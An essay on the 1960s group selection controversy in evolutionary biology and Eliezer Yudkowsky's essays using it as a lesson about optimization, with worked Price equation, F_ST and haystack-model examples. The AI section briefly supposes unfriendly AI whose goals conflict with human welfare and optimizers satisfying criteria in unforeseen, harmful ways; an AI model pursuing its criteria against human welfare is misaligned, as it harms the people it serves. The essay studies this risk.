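# The group selection controversy as a lesson about how optimization processes defy human expectations

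## What group selection is and what biologists claimed for it before 1966

The group selection controversy, which peaked in the 1960s, was a dispute among evolutionary biologists over whether natural selection produces traits that help a group of animals but harm the individuals in it. The main test case was breeding. Many animal populations stay about the same size from year to year, and some biologists thought the animals kept them steady by raising fewer young than they could, so that the group would not use up its food supply. By the 1970s most evolutionary biologists had rejected this idea.

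In 2007 and 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and errors of reasoning, discussed the episode in a series of essays. He argued that the biologists had based their predictions about evolution on what they would have liked it to do. He thought people were liable to make the same mistake about any optimization process, meaning any process that pushes outcomes toward some criterion, whether or not it has a mind. How well the episode supports his argument depends partly on what the biologists had claimed.

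### Selection within a group and between groups

Natural selection is a change in how common different versions of genes are. Animals of one species carry different versions of many genes. If the carriers of one version leave more surviving offspring than the carriers of another, the first version makes up a larger share of the next generation's genes. Nothing then checks whether the change was good for the population.

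Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) uses the example of a population of foxes that live on rabbits in a valley. If the foxes breed as fast as they can, they may eat all the rabbits and then starve. Suppose that some foxes carry a gene that makes them raise fewer cubs. All the foxes in the valley, including those without the gene, can eat the rabbits they spare. The foxes without the gene still raise more cubs, so the restrained foxes become a smaller share of the valley's population in every generation, even if their restraint helps the population as a whole.

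Adding a second valley changes the result. Suppose each valley has 100 foxes, of which 80 are restrained in the first and 20 in the second. In both valleys, unrestrained foxes leave a fifth more surviving cubs than restrained ones. The rabbit population holds up in the first valley, where each restrained fox leaves 1.5 surviving cubs on average, but crashes in the second, where each leaves 0.5. After the parents die, the first valley has 120 restrained foxes and 36 unrestrained, and the second has 10 and 48. The restrained share has fallen from 80 to 77 percent in the first valley and from 20 to 17 percent in the second, but it has risen from 50 to 61 percent across the two valleys combined.

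Both movements result from natural selection. The drop inside each valley is due to individual selection, in which some individuals leave more offspring than others in the same group. The overall rise is due to group selection, in which a heritable trait becomes more common because the groups that have more of it survive or multiply better. *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (Wilson and Wilson, 2008) describes the two as component vectors, often pointing in different directions, that add up to the total change. This example favours the restrained foxes because the valleys start out very different from each other. If nothing renews that difference, the unrestrained foxes will eventually take over both valleys. Mathematics and fieldwork are needed to determine how often nature meets the conditions for group selection to win.

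Biologists would call the foxes' restraint altruism, their term for any behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproduction and raises that of others. Motive doesn't matter, so an insect or a microbe can be an altruist.

### What the early group selectionists believed

The idea goes back to Darwin. In a passage of *The Descent of Man* (1871) that Wilson and Wilson quote, he observed that a high standard of morality gives a man little or no advantage over others of his own tribe but gives the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. Ronald Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane, who founded the mathematical theory of evolution, also saw that a trait that helps the group but puts its bearer at a disadvantage can spread only through selection between groups, though each discussed the subject only briefly. Many other biologists assumed that adaptations would appear at every level, in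 individuals, groups and species alike, without asking what selection could have produced them.

Wilson and Wilson illustrate this attitude with *Principles of Animal Ecology*, a 1949 textbook by the Chicago ecologist Warder Allee and four colleagues. It states that living things become likelier to survive "to the degree to which they harmoniously adjust themselves to each other". Yudkowsky names Allee as one of three biologists who believed that predators voluntarily restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. The textbook passage is vaguer, describing harmony in nature generally without mentioning predators or proposing a mechanism. Another of the three, the Australian zoologist J. L. Brereton, has only a small part in the later literature on the dispute. The third, V. C. Wynne-Edwards, had a definite theory of restraint, which he set out in a very long book.

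In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the Aberdeen zoologist Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals regulate their own density to keep it below the point of famine. A population that eats too much this year damages the food supply for later years, as a fishing fleet can, and starvation comes too late to prevent the damage. In his account, animals limit their density by competing for substitutes for food, such as a territory, a home site or a rank in the hierarchy. Convention sets the number of these prizes, and an animal that wins none may not breed at all.

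The animals need some measure of how crowded they are to hold their number at the right level. Wynne-Edwards thought their social displays provided it. Communal roosts, choruses and gatherings of males at mating grounds, in his view, let the animals gauge the size of the population and adjust their breeding before the food runs out. He extended this interpretation to the daily rise and fall of plankton in the sea. He believed that all social behaviour had begun in this way, and that a society was simply a group of animals competing for conventional prizes.

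A critic could accept much of this as a description but still ask why the loser of one of these contests should abide by the result, if an animal that ignored the convention and bred anyway would leave more descendants. Wynne-Edwards saw the problem. The Histories of Ecology blog post *Wynne-Edwards regarded groups as a third level of selection* (2011) reproduces a passage in which he dismissed both selection between individuals and selection between species as explanations of these social adaptations, and proposed a third level between them, the local population. He believed that populations that stay on the same ground for many generations could adapt as units. The better organized ones would outlive the others and "spread and multiply by colonising the ground vacated by less successful neighbouring communities" (quoted in the same blog's *What did Wynne-Edwards (1962) actually propose?*,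 2011).

The groups that Wynne-Edwards thought selection acted on were much closer to the foxes of a single valley than to a whole species. The usual summary of his view, that animals act for the good of the species, is therefore a little unfair to him. Peter Turchin repeats it in *For the Good of the Species* when he writes that Wynne-Edwards and his allies thought evolution could operate on whole species.

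Wynne-Edwards never showed that selection between such units was strong enough to outweigh selection within them. Wilson and Wilson, themselves defenders of group selection, write that he assumed it would usually prevail, then interpreted a vast array of animal behaviour on that assumption without weighing the two levels of selection in any particular case. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler made a related complaint in 1988, which Histories of Ecology quotes. Wynne-Edwards had evidence that some populations die out and others establish new ones, but such differences can have little effect on whether altruism spreads among the animals within each population.

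The theory still found a wide audience. In August 1964 Wynne-Edwards presented it to general readers in *Population Control in Animals*, an article in Scientific American. Near the end of the decade, in *Territorial Behavior and Population Regulation in Birds*, the ornithologist Jerram Brown found "widespread entertainment, and in some circles acceptance" of the idea that territorial behaviour significantly limits many bird populations. He noted that those who held this idea often added that territoriality had evolved through group selection because it limited populations.

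### The replies of Lack, Maynard Smith and Williams

David Lack, an ornithologist at Oxford, had the most direct alternative. After years of studying how many eggs birds lay, he held that a bird tends to lay the number from which it will raise the most young, which can be well below the number it is able to lay. Suppose a bird can turn its reserves into eight small eggs or four large ones. If one in four of the small eggs produces a survivor, and three in four of the large ones do, then eight eggs yield two surviving young and four eggs yield three. The bird that lays four eggs sacrifices nothing, because it raises more young than the bird that lays eight.

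Yudkowsky added the example of four big eggs and eight small ones to his essay as an afterthought, and the comments on it show why he might have needed the example. One reader objected that rabbits under stress reabsorb their fetuses. Another noted that humans, elephants and lions have fewer young at a time than spiders and frogs, and concluded that something must be restraining them. Yudkowsky replied that an animal is altruistic if it forgoes reproduction to improve the chances of others, but not if it delays reproduction to have more offspring over its lifetime.

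The two differ in what would happen to an individual that bred more. If it would end up with fewer surviving young, its small brood is an individual optimum, and selection within the group explains it completely. If it would end up with more, but holds back anyway to the benefit of the animals around it, it shows the breeding restraint that Wynne-Edwards's theory required. A small brood by itself is evidence for neither. The individual optimum also doesn't protect the food supply, since foxes that each raise the best possible number of cubs can still eat all the rabbits.

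John Maynard Smith, an evolutionary biologist at University College London, examined the theory in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964). He granted that Wynne-Edwards had made a persuasive case that behaviour helps to keep animal numbers in check, and questioned only the inference from this to group selection. He distinguished group selection from kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. William Hamilton, then a graduate student, had sketched that idea in a short note the year before. Maynard Smith then described a model of an imaginary population of mice living in haystacks. It suggested that restraint could spread only under narrow conditions, including that groups stay isolated for a time and start from one or a few founders. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8* calls this the most influential of the models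 that led biologists to reject group selection.

Gregory Pollock objected in 1989 that this criticism did not apply to Wynne-Edwards, who had always written about populations spread continuously over the land, not isolated groups. Histories of Ecology's *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012) answers this well by pointing out that Maynard Smith did not attribute isolated groups to Wynne-Edwards. He argued that the theory needed them, because without isolation unrestrained breeders would enter and take over. Wynne-Edwards had offered no other way to keep them out. Later theorists did, but their proposals support the general idea of group selection more than they support his 1962 book.

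The most influential reply was *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), by the American biologist George C. Williams. After hearing a talk by Alfred Emerson, one of Allee's co-authors, Williams had decided that if this was acceptable biology, he would rather do something else. He told Lack in a letter that the discussion of plankton in Wynne-Edwards's book made him wonder whether he had fallen for an elaborate joke. Yet Williams began his own book by agreeing with supporters of group selection that only selection between groups could explain an adaptation that exists for the benefit of a group. He then argued that such selection is almost always weak compared with selection within groups, and that the adaptations it was supposed to explain do not exist. He did not count families as groups, so help among close relatives was not evidence against his argument.

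In much of the book, Williams takes supposed group adaptations one at a time and explains each as an individual advantage or a side effect. A herd of fast deer escapes predators better than a herd of slow ones, but each deer runs to save itself, and the herd's safety is a side effect. His rule was that biologists should attribute an adaptation to no higher a level of organization than the evidence requires. If a bird leaves the most surviving offspring by laying a small clutch, for example, biologists should not attribute the clutch size to group selection.

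A rule of this kind assigns the burden of proof, and parsimony can't establish that animals never restrain themselves. Histories of Ecology calls Williams' chapter on group selection a piece of advocacy and points out that Williams himself described his reasons for doubting the process as a priori. The name "Williams' Rule" can also cause confusion, because David Sloan Wilson, in ProSocial World's *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, uses it for a different principle, that a group can evolve into an adaptive unit only through sufficiently strong selection at the level of the group. Wilson, who has spent his career defending group selection, thinks this principle has held up. He can accept it without conceding anything about how strong group selection is.

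### Dates to 2008

Williams's book persuaded most biologists without ending the argument. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, a doctoral dissertation on the history, concludes that there were several related debates where people usually see a single continuous one. The main dates up to Yudkowsky's essays are these:

- 1871: Darwin describes the advantage of one tribe over another in *The Descent of Man*.
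- 1949: Allee and his colleagues publish *Principles of Animal Ecology*.
- 1962: Wynne-Edwards publishes *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*.
- 1963: Hamilton publishes his note on altruism among animals that share genes.
- 1964: Maynard Smith answers Wynne-Edwards in *Nature*.
- 1966: Williams publishes *Adaptation and Natural Selection*.
- 1976: Richard Dawkins brings Williams's outlook to a large public in *The Selfish Gene*. In the same year Michael Wade reports an experiment in which he selected whole groups of flour beetles.
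- 1983: David Sloan Wilson reviews the controversy.
- 1994: Wilson (1994), in *Reintroducing Group Selection*, written with the philosopher Elliott Sober, argues that biologists had rejected group selection on mistaken grounds.
- 1996: William Muir reports selection on groups of domestic chickens.
- 2007: Yudkowsky publishes *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*.
- 2008: Around the turn of the year Wilson and Wilson's call to reopen the question appears in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*. In August Yudkowsky publishes *Anthropomorphic Optimism*.

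## The argument of the 2007 and 2008 essays

Yudkowsky wrote the essays for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning. He told readers in the comments on *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* that he had planned the group selection episode first. He had meant it to follow directly on a post about how people justify conclusions they have already reached, but he had to explain so much about evolution that the explanation got in the way of the point. He moved that material into separate essays and published them first, starting with *An Alien God* at the beginning of November 2007. The group selection essay followed on 7 November.

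Yudkowsky wrote about evolution to prepare readers for utility functions, which are rules that rank outcomes by how desirable they are. *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (December 2007) explains that readers who know some evolutionary biology can more easily picture a nonhuman optimization process without assuming that it works like a person. Each time he tried to write about utility functions, he had to go back and explain something else, and one of these attempts led to *Fake Optimization Criteria* (10 November 2007). *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (4 August 2008) returns to the same biologists to explain how they went wrong.

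### Purpose without a mind

Living things look designed, with a rabbit's legs suited to running and a fox's jaws to tearing, so before Darwin a designer was the natural explanation. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky points out that a crowd of gods working against each other would be a better guess than a single designer, because foxes look built to catch rabbits, which look built to escape them. Nobody designing a toaster oven would include one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away from them.

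The conflict arises because each species evolves separately. Fox genes become more or less common among foxes and rabbit genes among rabbits, and nothing coordinates the two. A gene spreads if its effects put more copies of it into the next generation. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Williams, who remarked that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of people. Rattle genes spread only if snakes with rattles leave more descendants, not because the rattle spares a passer-by a bite.

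Yudkowsky uses the name "Evolution Fairy" for an imaginary overseer who promotes genes because they seem like a good idea. Hardly anyone believes in such a being, but he thinks many people reason as if it existed, because they ask which genes would be "helpful" without asking what the genes would help.

Yudkowsky then discusses cruelty in nature. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive, and old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Numbing the caterpillar would take the wasp very little extra effort, and an elephant past breeding age would leave the same number of descendants if it died without pain. These would be good arguments in a negotiation with another person, but here, Yudkowsky writes, "There's no one to argue with." A gene that spares an animal pain does not spread just because it does its carrier no harm. It needs some effect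 that makes it more common, and a painless death for an elephant that has finished breeding has no such effect.

The phrase "blind idiot god" comes from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who used it for Azathoth, a mindless deity at the centre of the universe. Yudkowsky compared natural selection to a god because it isn't random. Over millions of years it builds intricate machinery, which makes it more like a designer than a random process. It is blind because it can't plan. In the human retina, the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and have to pass back through them to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer would turn the retina round. Evolution would have to make the change one mutation at a time, and a mutation that turned the cells without rerouting the nerves would blind the animal.

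Biologists can also calculate how weak evolution is as a designer. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives two standard formulas for a new mutation. N is the population size and s is the mutation's advantage, so s = 0.03 means its carriers leave 3 percent more offspring than other animals do.

- Chance that the mutation spreads through the population: 2s
- Average number of generations it takes if it does spread: 2 ln(N) / s

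A mutation with a 3 percent advantage, which is large, has only a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it takes 768 generations in a population of 100,000. A mutation that depends on another is much less likely to spread. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A, and 1 percent of the population carries A. B's average advantage is then 0.05 percent, and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. In practice A has to spread first, so complicated adaptations evolve one useful piece at a time, whereas a human programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

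Both formulas assume that the mutation helps its carriers. Inside a group of foxes, a gene for raising fewer cubs has a negative s.

### The case of the restrained foxes

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky imagines a hobbyist who keeps a toy ecology of foxes and rabbits. The foxes eat all the rabbits and starve. The annoyed owner would fix this by making the foxes breed less. Yudkowsky thinks the early group selectionists began with the same wish for a tidy result, then looked for a reason why nature would supply it and found one in selection between groups.

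He granted that mostly separate populations of restrained foxes might well die out less often and resettle the valleys where other foxes had starved. He objected that this was "possible but very difficult", because the unrestrained foxes eat the spared rabbits too. One commenter compared breeding restraint to getting rich by overpaying income tax. Each extra dollar reduces the national debt, but the payer's share of the benefit is too small to notice.

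Yudkowsky states the condition for restraint to spread as

C/B < F_ST

where C is the cost to the animal that holds back and B is the benefit to its neighbours. F_ST measures how much the groups differ genetically, from 0 when they are all alike to 1 when each is uniform. If holding back costs a fox one cub and lets its neighbours raise five more, C/B is 0.2, and restraint spreads only if F_ST is above 0.2. Yudkowsky describes F_ST as the average relatedness between an animal and a randomly chosen neighbour, which explains why it matters. The more alike neighbours are, the more of the benefit goes to other carriers of the restraint gene.

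Yudkowsky adds results from a computer simulation in which a group of only altruists was twice as fit as a group with none. Altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3 percent, each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced 20 percent of the animals that died. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish animals both persisted. Selfishness took over completely when the group size rose to 50, or when the fitness reduction rose to 6 percent. When the reduction exceeded 10 percent, altruism survived only in groups as small as about five members. He judged that foxes were unlikely to meet such conditions.

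A footnote in the book version of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* credits the inequality to a 1975 paper by David Sloan Wilson. Yudkowsky and Wilson could therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about how often real animals satisfy it. One reader asked which of Wilson's equations Yudkowsky meant, since the inequality looked more like Hamilton's rule for helping relatives.

Yudkowsky thought that evidence, rather than mathematics, had settled the dispute. He said that predators had turned out not to restrain their breeding, and that predator and prey populations "crash all the time". He gave no source for this and admitted that he had forgotten which species the argument was about, though in the comments he pointed to Williams's work on apparent cases of restraint.

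The beetles come next. In Yudkowsky's telling, Michael Wade saw that nature almost never provides the conditions for group selection to win, and so he created them in the laboratory. Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects that had few adults. Someone who expected restraint would predict insects that laid fewer eggs and had plenty to eat. Yudkowsky reports that the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". (A later commenter wrote that this was not a completely accurate account of the study.)

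He calls the outcome "massively obvious in retrospect". A group can have few adults because its members lay few eggs or because they eat the young, and selection for few adults does not favor the first over the second. He thinks a biologist who calmly asked what such selection would produce should have thought of cannibalism long before restraint. He concludes that the group selectionists never asked the question calmly. They already had an answer they found beautiful, so they had no reason to look for ugly ones.

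Another reader recalled the biologist Robert Trivers making a similar point about groups in general. Powerful group selection would probably produce animals that looked after their own group and treated outsiders badly, and few people would find that beautiful either.

Yudkowsky grants that an idea can be true even if somebody proposed it for a bad reason, and says people should be able to weigh a suggestion fairly even if it came from "a lunatic on LSD". But he argues that such an idea is unlikely to be true. There are so many possible adaptations that most of the work lies in picking out the few worth considering. If a biologist picks by taste, and taste has no connection with what makes genes spread, the pick will almost always be wrong, however carefully the biologist argues for it afterwards.

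### How a wish becomes a prediction

In *Fake Optimization Criteria*, Yudkowsky considers how trained scientists could fail to notice what they were doing. He observes that people can argue from practically any goal to practically any action. For example, an inquisitor could explain why God's infinite love required burning people at the stake. Yudkowsky suggests that this skill evolved because our ancestors lived in small political groups, where the people who left descendants were good at persuading the tribe that its interests matched their own.

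It is hard to prove that someone is doing this, because human motives are mixed and the world is complicated. Yudkowsky asks how one would show that Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe, would have resigned if he had cared only for the good of his country. It would help to compare what people said a goal required with what a decision-maker known to have only that goal did. He thinks natural selection comes close to being such a decision-maker. It is too crude to maximize inclusive fitness (an animal's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness), but inclusive fitness is the only thing it has ever selected for. He therefore compares Wynne-Edwards's prediction with the laboratory result. Wynne-Edwards expected group selection for small populations to produce restraint and enough food for everyone, but in the laboratory it produced cannibalism.

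Wade's experiment tests Wynne-Edwards's theory less directly than Yudkowsky suggests. Wynne-Edwards wrote about populations that outlast their neighbours and settle the ground they leave empty. Wade, as Yudkowsky describes the experiment, selected populations for having few adults. A population that eats its young might do very well at keeping adult numbers low but badly at outlasting its neighbours. Ordinary selection among the beetles also continued inside each group, so the result did not come only from the criterion Wade chose. The experiment can still show that selecting for small numbers gives surprising results, but it is weaker evidence that Wynne-Edwards was wrong about the process he described.

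Yudkowsky explains the psychological mechanism most fully in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. He asks the reader to imagine belonging to a tribe that will soon run short of food. A sensible proposal would be for each couple to have only one child until the shortage ends. Nobody would propose that couples have as many children as possible and then hunt down and eat each other's children, "especially the girls".

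The second plan never occurs to people, so they don't need to reject it. There are too many possible plans to examine them all, so an effective brain searches only where acceptable ones are likely to be and never considers hopping everywhere on one leg or chewing off one's own toes. Yudkowsky describes the brain as a search process that produces options ranking high in its owner's preferences, which makes it good at planning.

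People go wrong when they use their own search for plans to predict what a different process will do, because that process may rank the possibilities quite differently. Natural selection doesn't search in any order that resembles human preference. Yudkowsky thinks a mutation for eating other animals' young is about as simple as one for restraining one's own breeding, and that the first would quickly replace the second. The biologist predicts restraint because it is the only option that comes to mind.

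If the biologist then said "I would do it this way, so evolution will too", anyone could see the mistake. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely say this, even to themselves. When they are told that evolution doesn't work as they do, they find a reason why it would still reach the same answer, in this case that restrained groups survive better. He compares this to erasing everything above the bottom line of an argument and writing new steps that lead to it. The prediction now has a respectable theory behind it, but it is as likely to be wrong as before, because the biologist made the prediction first and found the theory afterward.

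J Thomas, a commenter, objected that people short of resources had very often turned to an ugly solution, enslaving their neighbours, making them work to feed the masters' children and keeping them from having children of their own. He thought Yudkowsky had overlooked this because he was a good man who expected other people to be fair, and so had "applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings". Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that eating girls would not occur to the reader and had not occurred to the group selectionists, not that no human being would think of it. He added that people who anthropomorphise usually mistake the habits of the rich world for those of humanity.

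The reply answers the objection, but if only people with a certain upbringing have the blind spot, he can't infer from how brains work that the group selectionists had it. He needs evidence from what they wrote.

Michael Vassar questioned Yudkowsky's claim that people evolved to believe their own arguments sincerely because sincere people persuade better. He asked for evidence, since his impression of the research on deception was that most people detect lies about as well as chance. If liars persuade just as well, sincerity needs another explanation. The rest of Yudkowsky's account would still hold, because it requires only that people rationalize, whatever the cause. Another commenter accused Yudkowsky of predicting the theory's downfall after the fact. This criticism is fair, since Yudkowsky himself called the result obvious in retrospect.

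### From foxes to artificial intelligence

Near the end of *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky mentions a "fairly heavy subtext" about unfriendly AI, his term for artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human welfare. Some readers had expected this, and one had asked in November 2007 whether he had now brought his audience to the point where he could start to talk about AI. He had also hinted at the subject when the economist Barkley Rosser complained that "tragedy" was an absurd word for an academic dispute in which nobody had died. Yudkowsky answered that his profession gave him an unusual view of how tragic this kind of thinking was likely to be. He summarized the problem by saying that people expect wonderful results from optimizing for some criterion, and "oops the real result is cannibalism".

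He says he sometimes meets the bare form of the fallacy in his own work, when people expect an AI to do what they would do. When he objects, they give reasons why any AI must reason as they do. In general, he says, optimism means ranking the possibilities by one's own preferences and then predicting one near the top. This works only if the process that decides the outcome ranks them similarly.

A reader wrote that the essay terrified her because every person and group seemed subject to the error. Yudkowsky replied, "And yet somehow, bridges stay up." Engineers want their bridges to stand as much as anyone, but they calculate the loads. He wanted the same kind of mathematics for AI, and thought people could discard every vaguely optimistic argument that some design would turn out friendly.

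Yudkowsky already had a use for the group selection story when he told it. By his own account of how people reason, that is a good reason to check whether he got the story right.

### What he conceded

Rosser edited the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, which had published a special issue on multilevel selection in January 2004. He told Yudkowsky that mathematical geneticists writing there had defended selection at higher levels, at least in principle. Yudkowsky answered that *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* already covered this. The essay accepted that populations have local structure, that this creates some selection between groups, and that biologists who leave it out will get the mathematics wrong. He added in the comments that no mathematical geneticist could deny this. Price's equation, which divides the change in a trait into a part between groups and a part within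 them, is true by definition.

He thought the open question was how strong selection between groups is. It might be tiny, large enough that biologists must routinely allow for it, or strong and steady enough over millions of years to build complex adaptations that greatly reduce individuals' own reproduction. He called only the last possibility old-style group selection, and he excluded cases where something else holds the group together, such as a cell wall, the shared genes of a single body, or rules that make cooperation benefit the individual.

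He gave special weight to these rules, writing that evolved enforcement mechanisms "change the game entirely". If animals attack a neighbour that breeds out of turn, holding back may be the neighbour's best option, and individual selection will favour it. He said the early group selectionists had not proposed any such mechanism. That may be a little hasty, since Wynne-Edwards did describe contests whose losers might not breed, and driving a rival off a territory is a form of enforcement.

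These concessions make the essay's target narrower than its title suggests. One commenter asked why Yudkowsky had attacked a discredited theory instead of current work, such as E. O. Wilson and Bert Hölldobler's on insects. The old theory suited his purpose better because he wanted an example of a mistake. He advised amateurs never to propose group selection, saying that they always seem to imagine a noble sacrifice with a beautiful result and never do any mathematics. He exempted professionals who do the calculations.

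### Five claims

With the concessions included, the argument comes to five claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Mathematical.** Selection between groups can favour a trait that is costly to individuals, but only under conditions that nature rarely provides.
2. **Observational.** Wild animals do not hold back their breeding for the good of the group, and predator populations crash.
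3. **Experimental.** When Wade selected groups of beetles for low numbers, they evolved cannibalism and not restraint.
4. **Psychological.** The early group selectionists predicted restraint because they found it beautiful, and worked out the theory afterwards to support it.
5. **General.** Other optimization processes, including artificial intelligence, will also meet their criteria in ways that people fail to foresee, and for the same reason.

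The first two claims could be true whatever the biologists' motives were. If only those two are true, the episode is an ordinary scientific error, in which some people overestimated a weak force and others corrected them. The beetle experiment matters because it is the only part of the story in which somebody applied group selection on purpose and got a result that, according to Yudkowsky, its supporters had never imagined. The fourth claim depends on what those supporters wrote and when, which neither a model nor an experiment can show. The first four claims cover only one kind of optimizer and one group of people making predictions about it, so the fifth also needs evidence from other optimizers.

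## What the mathematics says about when group selection works

Yudkowsky's mathematical claim is partly about whether selection between groups can ever favour a trait that reduces the fitness of the individuals that carry it, and partly about how often animals in the wild meet the conditions for this. Algebra can answer the first question and state the conditions exactly. The second requires measurement, since a model can only show how demanding the conditions are.

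### Dividing the change in two

In the early 1970s George Price derived the equation that separates the two levels of selection. For a population of altruists and selfish animals, it reads:

w × Δp = Cov(W, P) + E(W × ΔP)

Here p is the share of altruists in the whole population, and P is their share in one group. W is the average number of surviving offspring per member of a group, and w is the same average for the whole population. Δ means the change over one generation. The covariance, Cov, is positive if groups with more altruists also leave more offspring. The last term averages the changes inside the groups, giving more weight to groups that leave more offspring.

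Suppose one group of 100 animals contains 80 altruists and another group of 100 contains 20. Each altruist gives up 0.2 offspring and adds 2 offspring to its group, spread evenly across all members, including itself. If P is the fraction of altruists in a group, a selfish animal in that group has 1 + 2P offspring and an altruist has 1 + 2P − 0.2. Every animal passes its type on to its young.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
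|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Offspring per selfish animal | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 192 of 244 | 24 of 136 | 216 of 380 |
| Altruists' share, before and after | 0.80 → 0.787 | 0.20 → 0.176 | 0.50 → 0.568 |

Altruists average fewer offspring than their selfish neighbours in both groups, but more than selfish animals overall, because most altruists live in the group that does well. The groups average 2.44 and 1.36 offspring per member, 0.54 above and below the overall average of 1.9. Their shares of altruists are 0.3 above and below the overall share. The between-group term is therefore 0.54 × 0.3 = 0.162, and the within-group term is −0.032. Dividing their sum, 0.130, by 1.9 gives the rise of 0.068 in the share of altruists.

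The equation is a method of accounting, and its between-group term can include effects that groups didn't cause. If we replace the altruists with fast runners that leave three offspring each whatever their group, while slow runners leave one, the group with more fast runners grows faster. The between-group term is then positive, although no animal's success depends on its group. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies, Martins and Nomura (2026) warn that individual selection can contribute to the between-group term in this way. One remedy is contextual analysis, which Goodnight (2005) uses in *Multilevel selection* to test whether a group's make-up still affects an animal's fitness after accounting for the animal's own trait. This shows a group effect for the altruists but not for the runners.

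### The condition in the 2007 essay

The inequality that Yudkowsky quoted follows from the same model in a few lines. Write C for the altruist's cost and B for the total benefit it gives its group. A group's average fitness is then 1 + (B − C)P, and the two terms of the Price equation become:

- Between groups: (B − C) × V_b
- Within groups: −C × V_w

V_b is the variance in the altruists' share between groups. V_w is the average variance inside them, which for a single group is P(1 − P). Altruism spreads if the sum is positive, which means that B × V_b must be larger than C × (V_b + V_w). Dividing both sides gives

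C/B < V_b / (V_b + V_w) = F_ST

In the example V_b is 0.09 and V_w is 0.16, so F_ST is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. The cost divided by the benefit is only 0.1, well below F_ST, so the altruists gain.

If the groups are nearly alike, with 55 altruists in one and 45 in the other, F_ST drops to 0.01, far below 0.1. The group with more altruists still leaves more offspring, 199 against 181, but the altruists' share of the whole population falls from 0.50 to 0.476. With these costs and benefits, altruists break even only when one group has about 66 altruists and the other has 34.

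The inequality is also Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, as one of Yudkowsky's readers suspected. Under this rule, altruism spreads if C/B is less than r, the relatedness between the helper and those it helps. In the example, the average altruist lives in a group that is 68 percent altruists, and the average selfish animal in one that is 32 percent altruists. The difference, 0.36, is r. Altruists therefore gain 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 more offspring than selfish animals from the altruism around them, and lose 0.2 through their own. Their net advantage is 0.52, the gap between 2.16 and 1.64 in the table.

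The multilevel account is based on comparisons between groups and then between animals within them. The inclusive fitness account is based on what an altruist loses and how much of the benefit reaches other altruists. Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, shows that the two are identical in standard models, because the correlation between group members equals the fraction of the variance that lies between groups. Hamilton came to this view after encountering Price's work. According to Wilson and Wilson, he realized that altruists decline in frequency within families too, and that their genes spread only because families with more altruists contribute more to the next generation. He also saw that any positive correlation between altruists would be enough, whether or not it came from shared ancestry.

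The match between group selection and inclusive fitness depends on the fitness formula. If restraint helps only once half the group practises it, an altruist's contribution is worth nothing in one group and a great deal in another, so no single benefit B describes it. A theorist can still calculate an average B, but it changes as the population changes. Some theorists go further, including van Veelen, Simon and Luo in *A simple model of group selection that cannot be analyzed with inclusive fitness*. Of the 68 studies in Martins and Nomura's review that discuss equivalence, 12 affirm it without reservation, 3 reject it and 53 accept it with qualifications, most often that it depends on the case. None of this makes breeding restraint easier or harder to evolve, because a fox that gains by restraint in one correct account of the model also gains by it in the other.

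### How groups come to differ

The example began with two very different groups. The simplest explanation for such a difference is chance. If each group starts with n animals drawn at random from the whole population, F_ST averages 1/n. With C/B at 0.1, altruism then spreads only in groups of fewer than ten.

Even that case doesn't involve altruism as defined here. In a group of five, each supposed altruist gets back a fifth of the 2 offspring it adds, or 0.4, which is more than the 0.2 it gives up. It therefore has more offspring than it would have had by being selfish, though its neighbours gain more still. Selection favours real sacrifice only if groups differ more than they would by chance after a single round of random mixing.

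Maynard Smith's haystack model, which Fog describes in *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations*, adds the passage of time. A few mice colonise each haystack early in the season, and their descendants stay there until the haystacks disappear. All the mice then mix, and new founders colonise the next season's haystacks. Altruistic mice limit what they eat while selfish mice eat more than they need, so a haystack of altruists sends more mice into the general population.

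Maynard Smith made a harsh assumption about mixed haystacks. If a haystack had any selfish mice in it, they would replace all the altruists before the season ended. The consequences are easy to work out in a simplified version where each founder passes its type on unchanged and an all-altruist haystack produces three times as many mice as any other:

- With one founder per haystack, altruism always spreads.
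- With two, it spreads only if more than half of all the mice are already altruists.
- With three or more, it never spreads.

When each haystack has two founders, a new mutation for restraint would be unlikely to spread, because a rare altruist almost always shares its haystack with a selfish founder and its line disappears.

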